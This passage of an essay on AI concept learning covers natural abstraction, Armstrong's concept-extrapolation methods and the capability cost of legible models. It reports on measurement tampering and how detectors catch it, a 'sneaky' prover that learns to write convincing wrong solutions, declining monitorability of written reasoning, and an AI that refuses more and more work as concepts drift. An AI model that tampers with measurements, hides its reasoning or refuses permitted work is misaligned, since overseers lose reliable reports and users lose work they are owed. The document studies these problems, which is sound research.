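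This would explain what is wrong with Watanabe's count, which treats properties as unrelated, while those of real birds come in clusters. Suppose two species differ in 20 traits, and each bird has a 90% chance of having its species' version of each trait, independently of the other traits. The majority of any five traits then identifies the species correctly 99% of the time. Species therefore comes close to meeting both conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. It accounts for the correlations between traits, and different groups of traits are each enough to identify it. Learning that a bird is "either swan A or the duckling" reveals nothing else about it.

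Emeralds are green because of traces of elements such as chromium, which have the same effect whatever the date. A sceptic could redefine chromium and light to match "grue", but Wentworth's hypothesis is about the concepts that real learners acquire, so the logical possibility of other languages would not refute it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth looked for the few differences in belief that account for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI. His best guess was that they disagree about natural abstraction. When he supposed that natural abstraction fails, his other expectations were close to Yudkowsky's.

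Readers of that post discussed the extreme case of an AI that models everything as quantum fields. If its developers trained it to match a philosopher's judgements, it might match them perfectly without having any concept of a philosopher. After training, its goal might refer to the sound waves in one region of air, even though the philosopher has left and those waves no longer carry the philosopher's voice.

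One reader replied that such an AI would get a lot of practice finding people's words in its simulations, because it needs those words to predict text. On this view, the remaining danger is the ordinary risk that a model generalizes badly. The example also gives the AI practically unlimited computing power, whereas Wentworth expects shared concepts because real learners have to compress.

### Do models converge?

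Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from programs that learned without any human examples. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the internal activity of a program that learned chess only by playing against itself encoded many concepts that human players use.

Other researchers compare models with one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They used about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar, then counted how many of these were also among the ten nearest when a language model represented the captions. Better language models matched vision models more closely.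 The highest overlap was about 16%, against roughly 1% by chance, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained a more practical result in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained a program to translate embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent texts, from one model's format into another's without ever showing it the same text in both formats. In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct embeddings, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This could hardly have worked unless the models arranged texts in similar ways.

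By 2026, the evidence for convergence between vision and language was in dispute. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour comparison with up to millions of examples, and agreement fell substantially. In a set of 1,000 pictures, a terrier's nearest neighbours may simply be the other dogs, so two models can agree if both recognize dogs. They must make much finer distinctions to agree when there are millions of pictures and the nearest neighbours may be other terriers in the same pose.

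In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. After a correction based on shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched to a significant degree on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. This is a problem for drawing a conservative boundary, because the designer needs to know how far is too far.

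Models could also agree with one another and disagree with people. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared image models with people who picked the odd one out of three pictures. This task is close to an experimental version of Goodman's suitcases. Larger models matched people's choices no better than smaller ones, while the training data and objective made much more difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable learner ends up with human concepts.

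Most of these comparisons also call for caution because the models were trained on human records. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to put online, so two models may share a concept because people have it, whether or not it reflects a natural division in the world. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned without human games, but people invented chess, and its rules are far simpler than the outside world.

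The game of Go shows that a good concept can still be far from safe. KataGo, a program that learned mainly from its own games, plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though the opponent was weak at ordinary Go. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Human players learned to use the same strategy. The rules of Go determine exactly whether a group of stones can survive, and KataGo judges this well in ordinary games, but it failed on a shape that rarely occurred in those games.

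### Which departures are harmless

Suppose Wentworth is right and every capable learner acquires the same concept of a dog. A mirrored dog has fur, four legs and a bark, so the shared concept would probably include it. The learners would also agree that it can't digest ordinary food and that its black patch has changed sides. They would still need some reason to treat the inability to digest food as disastrous but the moved patch as unimportant.

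Natural facts can define a concept without determining which departures from it are harmless. The molecule carvone comes in two mirror-image forms, one smelling of spearmint and the other of caraway. Chemists agree on which is which. But if a factory making spearmint flavouring produced the mirror-image form instead, the batch would be useless for spearmint gum but suitable for rye bread. Similarly, a mirrored screw won't fit an ordinary nut because its thread runs the wrong way, while a mirrored screwdriver works as well as before. Physics explains both results, but the mirrored screw is a failure only because somebody wanted to use it with an ordinary nut.

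The iteration argument is therefore right that a useful system needs some information about what people want, but it may need much less than a full account of human values. Suppose a system can describe 1,000 possible effects of an operation in terms that a dog's owner understands, and the owner cares about ten of them. Picking out those ten takes about 78 bits of information, roughly as much as 17 random letters. The owner can put "able to eat ordinary food" on the list without having heard of mirror-image molecules, and the list then covers every way of losing that ability, including undiscovered ones.

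The list is so short only because the system already has the concept of eating and connects it to the right thing in its world model. If natural abstraction fails or the translation is wrong, the owner would also have to convey the concept, and the examples would again be ambiguous. An owner can also leave out an effect that matters. The system could ask about any effect the owner hadn't marked as important or unimportant, but then it would also ask about the black patch.

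## Keeping concepts fixed or extending them as the world changes

An owner lists the effects that matter in the world as it is, but the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. The definition worked because when the heart stopped, everything else that mattered about death followed: the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons began to replace hearts, and someone whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

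The police AI had no part in that change, but an AI can also cause such changes by doing what its designers allow. An AI that helps people apply for jobs might have been trained when a well-written letter was evidence of the applicant's effort. If it helps everyone write a good letter, good letters stop being evidence of effort, even though every step the AI took was familiar. Refusing to help wouldn't prevent this, because applicants would use other systems.

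Small changes add up quickly when a concept depends on many features. Suppose a box exactly fits the true cases, which are spread evenly inside it, and the range of every feature then shifts by 1% of its width each year. After one year, the old box still contains 99% of cases if there is one feature, but only 37% if there are 100 independent features. After five years, the 100-feature box contains only 0.6%. This example is pessimistic because real features seldom all drift at once.

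An AI that keeps to a concept's original boundary will refuse more and more of its work as the world changes, until its operators either stop using it or widen the boundary. They will probably widen it one case at a time. A manager approves an exception, the exception becomes a new example of the concept, and the next request differs only slightly from that example. After 50 approvals, the AI may be doing something nobody would have accepted at the start, even though no one decided to change the concept.

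### Several heirs to one concept

Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation is a way to make such changes deliberately. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes of ontology where it is unclear what to do. Some concepts leave little choice about how to extend them, such as energy, whose meaning changed slightly with relativity. Others can be extended in several ways. The everyday idea of "hot" led both to the physicist's temperature and to the neuroscience of how heat feels. An AI keeping a room comfortably warm would have to choose between them, because humid air feels hotter than dry air at the same temperature.

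Armstrong's method generates several extensions of a concept that all fit the labelled examples but disagree about new cases. A person then chooses one, or the AI acts on a cautious mixture of them. A KWIK learner also compares hypotheses, but its designer has to supply them, whereas Armstrong's method uses new, unlabelled data to help find them.

He illustrated this with pictures of one handwritten digit above another. In the labelled pictures, the digits are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could sort these pictures by any of hundreds of details, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. When new pictures show a zero above a one, sorting by the top digit gives a different result from sorting by the bottom digit. If the new pictures instead combined the left half of a zero with the right half of a one, other hypotheses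 about how to sort them would be worth considering.

A program with only one hypothesis, such as the tank classifier that had learned to classify by brightness, queries the wrong cases. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this failure with a toy classifier.

Other groups developed similar methods. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree as much as possible on new data. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee and colleagues, introduced DivDis, which learns several hypotheses and then selects one, for example by using a few labels from the new data.

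Armstrong's version is called ACE, for "algorithm for concept extrapolation". Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, described a form of it for yes-or-no questions about images and text. In the simplest case, two classifiers learn from the same labelled data. For each unlabelled picture $x$, the algorithm calculates how likely it is that the first classifier answers no and the second yes. It puts the $k$ pictures with the highest probabilities in a set $A$. It does the same for the opposite pattern to get a set $B$. It then trains both classifiers as if these disagreements were correct, by minimizing

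$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in A}\big[-\log p_1(0\mid x)-\log p_2(1\mid x)\big]+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in B}\big[-\log p_1(1\mid x)-\log p_2(0\mid x)\big]$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifiers' probabilities, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Suppose the first classifier gives a picture a 60% chance of showing a happy person and the second gives it 30%. The probability that the first says yes and the second no is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If that is among the highest values, training pushes the first classifier towards yes and the second towards no. A small accidental difference can grow in this way into two distinct concepts.

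The designer sets $k$ from an estimate of the mix rate, the share of new cases on which the concepts disagree. If the estimate is too high, the algorithm forces the classifiers to disagree about ordinary cases, so the designer should choose a value that the true rate is unlikely to fall below. The method also becomes harder to use with more concepts. Two concepts can disagree in two ways, but ten can disagree in 1,022 ($2^{10}-2$), and the new data may contain few examples of most of them.

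### Faces, tanks and coins

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*, from Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked, introduced a simple test. Every labelled photograph of a smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it, and every labelled photograph of a face without a smile has "SAD", so the labels don't reveal whether the task is to read the faces or the words. The unlabelled photographs include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". An algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for text, without labels for any of the mixed pictures.

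Aligned AI reported a score of 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled photographs were mixed. The average over mix rates from zero to 30% was 90.3%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because an algorithm can reach 75% by mostly random behaviour. Two identical text readers would also average 75%, since they would get every word and half the expressions right.

A commenter objected that this is a clustering problem. A program could sort the photographs into four groups, use the labels to identify two of them, and pair the groups in the two possible ways. The objection is fair for this dataset, which was built so that exactly two features vary separately. The commenter added that an AI prepared for every way a concept might split would need more than two classifiers.

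Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated a version of the tank story. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days, and it learned to sort by brightness. Their algorithm found a second hypothesis. To show what this hypothesis meant, they displayed the new pictures on which the two hypotheses disagreed most. A glance at two of these pictures was enough to tell which hypothesis was about tanks. They published no accuracy figures or technical details, so the result is only a demonstration.

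In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels of a computer game in which a character starts on the left and has to collect a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. The coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. In one level, the standard agent, with the coin visible behind it, jumped against the right-hand wall forever.

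The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. It then produced two possible reward functions from its records, one for each goal. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at one picture typical of each reward and chose the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

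| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues reported a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, but they counted only the gain over random moves. The share of levels completed rose by about a fifth. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agents had also seen some of the new levels in advance, so part of the gain may come from practice. Still, one answer from a person settled which of two goals the agent should pursue, and the agent with the chosen reward turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall.

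### How well does the published method work?

The algorithm behind the CoinRun result was proprietary, so the result was difficult to check independently. Daniels and colleagues published a version two years later, but it covers classification, not game-playing. Aligned AI partly funded that work, and Armstrong co-wrote it.

On six datasets, ACE did best when the designer's estimate of the mix rate was close to the true rate. With an estimated minimum of 10%, it outperformed the other methods when the true rate was 10% and got worse as that rate rose. With an estimated minimum of 50%, it outperformed them at true rates of 50% or more and did poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues used the correct test labels to match each classifier to a concept, so these scores depend on someone choosing the right classifier afterwards.

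They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The labels identify the bird. Most birds appear on the matching background, but the labelled pictures include some exceptions. The last column gives each method's lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Bird | Background | Birds in the hardest combination |
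|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, minimum of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

ACE's clearest advantage over DivDis was in recognizing backgrounds. In the last column, the two differ by less than DivDis varies between runs. With the wrong minimum, ACE scored 17 points lower in that column, a drop larger than its entire gain over DivDis. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several minimums and keeping the highest one that does not greatly increase its error on unlabelled data. But they used the correct answers to help choose the cut-off, and a designer would not have those answers.

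Another test resembled the SmartVault. An AI could tamper with measurements so that a bad outcome looked good, and a detector had to separate real successes from fake ones. The best existing method looked for evidence of tampering. Given one real success and one fake, it ranked them correctly 98.5% of the time in a simulated diamond vault. ACE came within one percentage point of that without using the measurements from cases where tampering was possible. The existing method also relies on having several measurements, some of which a clumsy tamperer might miss, so ACE could be useful against an AI that misses none of them. On a second dataset, made of generated stories, ACE did worse than the best method but much better than simpler ones. The largest model in these tests had about a billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems.

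Researchers outside Aligned AI have found this family of methods fragile. According to *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, using the second-best design choice could reduce accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Waterbirds and another standard dataset, and generating more hypotheses did not solve the problem. Daniels and colleagues also acknowledge that two classifiers can fit all the labels while learning to disagree about something irrelevant. If one classifier tracked brightness and the other tracked the colour of the grass, a person choosing between them could not pick one that detects tanks.

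### An AI chief executive and its teddy bears

In all these tests, a person could look at the new case and say what the concept should cover. In a thought experiment by Armstrong, a person can only partly do so. An AI runs a company, and its developers have used examples of good and bad business decisions to train it to raise the share price. It switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue. Shareholders receive the first bears at the annual meeting, and everything then happens as the AI planned. The public is appalled, the government bans any more bears, and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only bears in existence, which are good listeners, manage their owners' online accounts well, and bring their owners great prestige.

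The AI has unexpectedly replaced a rising share price with another benefit, but people know how to judge the swap. They can estimate what the bears are worth to their owners, subtract the value of the lost shares, and ask shareholders whether they would accept it. If the AI doesn't know, it can ask, much as the CoinRun agent did.

Whether anyone should create the bears is a harder question. Armstrong was uneasy about the brain tissue, but pointed out that the bears are not human and that people already keep less sentient animals as pets. He wanted to know more about whether the bears could suffer, and thought he might decide either way. He also suspected that people's judgments would depend on how they heard about the bears and which comparison they thought of first.

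If a question has an answer that some people don't know, learning more facts should lead people to agree. But suppose 1,000 people learn everything about the bears. Half first hear the bears compared with pets, and 70% of this group approve. The other half first hear the bears compared with servants bred to order, and 30% approve. An AI that asked one person would get a definite answer, but that answer would depend heavily on which comparison the AI had used.

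An AI that can predict this effect can also choose which answer it gets. Armstrong suggested giving such an AI examples of manipulative and honest questions, so that it learns to prefer the honest ones. But people have to label those examples too, and a capable enough AI could foresee and influence the labels. He concluded that at some point people would have nothing left to teach it.

Asking more people helps only if the AI keeps track of how they disagree. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) criticize the common practice of combining labels in ways that erase disagreement. In the bear example, the combined result would be 50% approval, which hides how much the comparison mattered. Disagreement can also be noise. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports that whether a group of models should preserve or suppress disagreement depends on how the labellers disagree.

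### What should caution mean when nobody has the answer?

One option is to act only on plans that every serious extension of the concept accepts. Armstrong proposed a measure of how difficult this is:

$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) \;-\; m\!\left(\sum_r f(r)\,r\right)$$

Here $r$ is a reward function that fits the data, $f(r)$ is its weight (the weights sum to 1), and $m$ is the highest expected score the AI could get under a given reward. The first term is the score the AI could achieve on average if it knew which reward was right, and the second is the best expected score it can get on the weighted mixture. Suppose two rewards have equal weight and the best plan for each scores 10. If some plan scores 9 on both, the gap between the two terms is 1, and it matters little which reward is right. If no plan averages more than 5 across the two rewards, the gap is 5, and the AI can do no better than a plan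 that scores 10 on one reward and 0 on the other.

A large gap is therefore a reason for the AI to be careful, but it doesn't determine what the AI should do. Averaging the rewards, as the prudent CoinRun agent did, isn't especially cautious, since such an agent may also walk through lava. A worst-case rule keeps the AI from overriding a view that might be right, but it also lets any view included in the calculation rule out an action.

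It may be more useful to define caution as keeping a decision open. If the company doesn't make the bears, people can still decide to allow them in ten years, but if it makes 500, somebody has to look after or destroy 500 creatures that may be able to suffer. Not making them is therefore the cautious choice, whether or not the old moral categories are right. This reasoning works only if waiting is close to harmless. That seems true of the bears, since few people would think they had a duty to create them, but in medicine someone is often suffering while others deliberate.

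### A patient whose treatment changes her mind

Suppose a hospital AI arranges treatment only with the patient's consent. Its training records come from treatments that didn't change what patients wanted, so patients who agreed beforehand still agreed when asked later. A new implant, however, relieves severe depression partly by changing what patients want.

Some new cases are easy to decide. If a clinic put the implant into someone who had refused it, the patient might wake up delighted. Counting that delight as consent would allow the clinic to treat anyone by force. Nearly everyone would reject extending the concept this way, and the AI could find that out by asking one question.

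In a harder case, a patient agrees to have the implant for a year and signs an instruction to remove it then, even if she objects. At the end of the year, she wants to keep it. She says she has never been happier, and the implant is part of the reason she says so. "Consent" could be extended to follow either the wish she had before the implant or the wish she has now.

If the AI **keeps the old concept and refuses**, it neither arranges the removal nor helps maintain the implant, because the old concept gives no clear answer. The best argument for this policy is that its mistakes are easier to see. If the AI refuses too often, patients complain and somebody can correct it, but if it wrongly accepts an implant that makes people content, the people harmed may never complain. Refusing still affects the patient, though, and which of her two wishes is met depends on how the device works. She keeps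 the implant if it runs by itself and loses it if it needs a new battery every year.

Keeping a concept fixed also preserves the mistakes of the people who supplied the examples. An AI that learned about consent from hospitals where doctors asked a husband before operating on his wife would continue to treat the husband's permission as consent. Armstrong's example is the American declaration that "all men are created equal", which its drafters did not take to mean votes for women. He sees women's suffrage as a fairly direct extension of the declaration and counts it as a successful extrapolation. An AI that had kept the original meaning would have opposed that change.

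**Extending the concept automatically** could let an AI that does this well treat all 240 such patients a year consistently and without delay. People could not answer every small question that would come up, since each new model of the implant would differ a little from the last. People's extensions can also depend on accidents, as seems to have happened with the bears.

But the AI would get no sign that it had made a mistake. In *Value generalisation 2*, one of a series of posts from 2026, Armstrong argues that an AI can use experiments to test its concept of an atom, but not to test a value. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* adds that even unlimited observation would not supply the moral choices. The implant makes this worse because, if the AI lets patients keep their implants and then learns from their satisfaction, each mistake adds another satisfied patient who seems to confirm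 the rule.

Women's suffrage supports this policy less than it first appears to. In 1776, people could have interpreted the declaration in many ways, including as applying only to property-owning men. Votes for women seem like its natural extension partly because we already hold the values that support them. An AI that extended the declaration in 1776 might have arrived at women's suffrage sooner, or it might have settled the matter in a way that people today would find appalling.

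The AI would also have to notice which facts matter. Armstrong tested this with the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. He told Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's language model, that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model insisted that the fellow was clearly human. It recognized the similarity to the old story and recommended using a chicken, but did not ask whether the fellow might be one. A single informal trial proves little, and a commenter objected that a few words contain far less information than the sight of a chicken. But a hospital AI would often work from written notes too, and a note that reads "patient happy, wishes to continue" leaves out the implant's part in that wish.

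Armstrong thinks a method for extending values would probably also help an AI extend its other concepts, which would make it more capable, so he does not claim that this research is safe. He still wants to develop the method while AI systems are weaker, because he believes no AI can be aligned without it.

**Pausing while people decide** leaves the decision to those who have to live with it. They already have institutions for making it, such as parliaments, and Franklin and colleagues point out that much of parliaments' legal work is to clarify concepts when new situations arise. The process can be slow. Surgeons performed the first human heart transplant in 1967 and kept operating in the years before an American commission proposed a uniform legal definition of death, including brain death, in 1981.

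A rough calculation can show when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose 20 patients a month reach the end of their year. If the AI adopts a rule now, there is a 30% chance that people will later reject it, and replacing it would take two years. The expected number of patients treated under a rejected rule is 30% of 480, or 144. A six-month pause delays 120 patients. If it lowers the chance of rejection to 10%, the expected number falls to 48. The pause then spares an expected 96 patients a wrong decision, so it is worthwhile if delaying a patient does less than 80% as much harm as a wrong decision. For a patient who might die during the delay, it could easily do more.

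The hospital still has to decide what to do with each patient during the pause. If doctors can do it safely, they could switch off a patient's implant for a week and ask her again. If she gives the same answer with the implant on and off, they can follow it without settling what consent means. If her answers differ, they at least know the disagreement is real. But switching the implant off against her present wishes already gives some priority to her earlier self.

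The hospital can avoid part of this problem by asking every patient, before the operation, to agree to such a week and to say which answer should count. For patients like her, a pause is then the best of the three policies. But the AI could extend the concept on its own to a new model of the implant that works the same way. The same reasoning favours holding the public debate early. If a tenth of voters already have implants that make them approve of implants, a close vote may depend on preferences the technology produced.

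## What these limits cost in capability and competition

An AI developer that pauses its work for six months might worry that a rival will overtake it in that time. The competitiveness cost of a safety limit is the extra resources or lost performance compared with a system without the limit. If this cost is too high, developers who accept the limit may lose their customers to developers who don't, and the limit will protect very few people.

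Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Requiring the AI to describe the disease in terms people can understand may mean it needs more training compute to perform equally well. This requirement may also limit its performance if the best account of the disease relies on concepts that nobody understands. Under conservative limits, the AI may also lose time while doctors answer its questions, and it may reject a good treatment because nobody has tried anything like it. A developer can buy more compute, but spending more does much less to overcome a performance limit set by human understanding.

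Taylor and colleagues, crediting Christiano, also warn that safety techniques have to keep working as systems become more intelligent, or large gaps will open between what people can achieve safely with AI and what they can achieve efficiently. A limit that reduces efficiency only slightly today may therefore still fail if the loss grows as systems become more capable.

### Turning a compute penalty into a delay

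Suppose a legible model needs $k$ times as much training compute as an ordinary model with the same performance. A developer with no more compute than its rivals then has to wait until the largest training runs have grown by a factor of $k$. If they grow fivefold a year, the wait is

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 5} \text{ years}$$

The delay is about three months for $k = 1.5$ and a year for $k = 5$. If compute only doubled each year, the delay for $k = 1.5$ would be seven months. It would be shorter than three months if algorithms also became more compute-efficient and legible models benefited too.

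The delay stays constant as long as $k$ does. If $k$ instead starts at 1.5 and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, the delay grows by about 3.6 months a year.

| Years from now | Delay if $k$ stays at 1.5 | Delay if $k$ grows with compute | Value of $k$ if it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | 4 |
| 5 | 3 months | 21 months | 17 |
| 10 | 3 months | 39 months | 190 |

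A rich developer could make up for a fixed $k$ of 1.5 by spending 50% more on training, but no developer could spend 190 times as much as its rivals.

### A language model with named concepts

The most direct evidence on this cost comes from Guide Labs, a company that offers its own legible language model to users. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built it. Guide Labs put a module between the model's main network and the final layer that predicts words. The module splits the activation that passes between them, $h$, into three parts:

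$$h = c + u + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is the contribution of 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and $u$ is the contribution of about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without names. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is a side channel like those in some concept bottleneck models. Because the final layer is linear, each word's score is exactly the sum of these three contributions.

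Madsen and colleagues added the module to autoregressive models, which predict the next token of a text, and to diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. They trained several sizes of each kind of model, with and without the module, at each of four compute budgets. They then fitted a curve $L = aC^{\alpha}$ to the lowest prediction error $L$ at each budget $C$.

| Kind of model | Exponent $\alpha$ without the module | Exponent $\alpha$ with the module |
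|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

They call this a "small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". A more negative exponent means errors fall faster as compute grows, so these results show no sign of a growing penalty. All four of their legibility measures also improved with more compute. For example, the module detected concepts more accurately, and more of each prediction passed through it.

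But a shift in an exponent is not a fixed value of $k$, so the paper's fitted exponents don't establish one, and the three-month delay remains an illustration. Taken literally, the exponents mean that every tenfold increase in compute improves the legible models relative to the ordinary ones, by about 2% for autoregressive models and 4% for diffusion models, so legible models would eventually be better. Madsen and colleagues have a more modest explanation. They used the same list of concepts for every size of model, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in a model with 8 billion. This probably hurt the smallest legible models' performance, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

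The evidence also covers a narrower range of compute than Madsen and colleagues describe. They write of three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, but the budgets behind the fitted curves span a factor of about 50, or about 30 for the models with the module. Guide Labs' full model, Steerling-8B, used about 250 times the largest of those budgets. One of the two formulas fitted to the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual error was 2.72. That is fairly close for such a large extrapolation, and it suggests that legible models keep improving in a regular way. But Guide Labs didn't train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, so nobody knows how much better that model would have been.

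Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which they estimate had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The other six averaged 57.8%, and the best, OLMo 2, reached 67.3%. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of tests, while five of the other models averaged 45.4%. Steerling-8B's average was 10% below that of those five models on the first set and 26% below on the second, though some of the increase may come from the change of tests. The models also differ in their data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect on scores.

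### How much legibility did the module buy?

Madsen and colleagues removed the side channel, $\varepsilon$, from a smaller test model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that everything had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, the score fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. They call the penalty large and persistent, and they kept the side channel partly because they didn't know how the penalty would change at larger scale. The small offset therefore applies to a model that may bypass its readable concepts, and a stricter limit reduces performance more.

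In the final version of Steerling-8B, about 89% of the size of each prediction's score came through the module, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. The named concepts mostly describe the topic of a passage, and a language model rated how well they matched their names at an average of 3.8 out of 5. The module reads only the output of the main network, whose computation has no labels. So a user could learn that a sentence about a medicine drew on the concept of toxicity, but not how the model determined that the dose was safe.

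The overhead shrinks with scale only if the list of concepts stays the same. Guide Labs hopes to use millions of concepts eventually. With a million named concepts, about 30 times the present number, the module would be roughly as large as the rest of an 8-billion-parameter model. The longer list would take up a smaller share of a bigger model, but a bigger model might also need more concepts to describe what it had learned. The compute budgets also exclude labelling more than a trillion tokens of training text.

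### Rewarding correct answers

Steerling-8B's training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Developers of leading models then use reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Reinforcement learning can make a model less legible, and there is older evidence that restoring legibility reduces accuracy.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and later became largely unintelligible. They gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. The contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where people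 most needed to check its work.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model with a game. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates as correct. These solutions must actually be correct when the prover plays its helpful role, and wrong when it plays its sneaky role. A fresh verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, and the next round begins.

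By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model had. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax, a term from their colleague Jan Leike.

The game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak, illegible provers, and when it had used as much as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases. If the lower limit is real, a verifier that never improved would soon be too weak. If the prover's training compute grew fivefold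 a year, the verifier's compute would fall from a thousandth of the prover's to a ten-thousandth in about 17 months. Human checkers don't improve much from year to year either, although they can use AI tools.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss of capability by letting the model reason without restriction and then write a separate proof for people to check. This could work well in mathematics, where a valid proof is enough however it was found. It is less suitable for a plan that might have hidden side effects, because a convincing justification could leave out the consideration that made the model choose the plan.

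Models that reason step by step usually do it in ordinary language, so developers have had one form of legibility while giving up almost nothing. But OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a decline in how well people can monitor its models through their written reasoning. The experiment with grade-school mathematics shows one way this can happen, although the cause may be different in a far more capable model. A developer that wants to keep this kind of oversight may now have to give up some performance.

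### Can people learn a machine's concepts?

Restricting an AI to human concepts limits its capability only to the extent that people can't learn new ones. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) tested whether chess grandmasters could learn concepts from AlphaZero, a self-taught program that plays better than any human.

They looked for each concept as a direction $v$ in the program's internal activity. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. Let $z_t^+$ be the program's activity at step $t$ of the continuation it chose, and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same step of a worse one. Schut and colleagues searched for the direction with the smallest total weight that ranks the chosen continuation at least as high at every step:

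$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

They also looked for directions that the chosen continuation avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

Many of the candidate concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept. This version had rarely picked the right moves in such positions, and they kept a concept only if training improved its play on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because human games could explain them as well as AlphaZero's own games.

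Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

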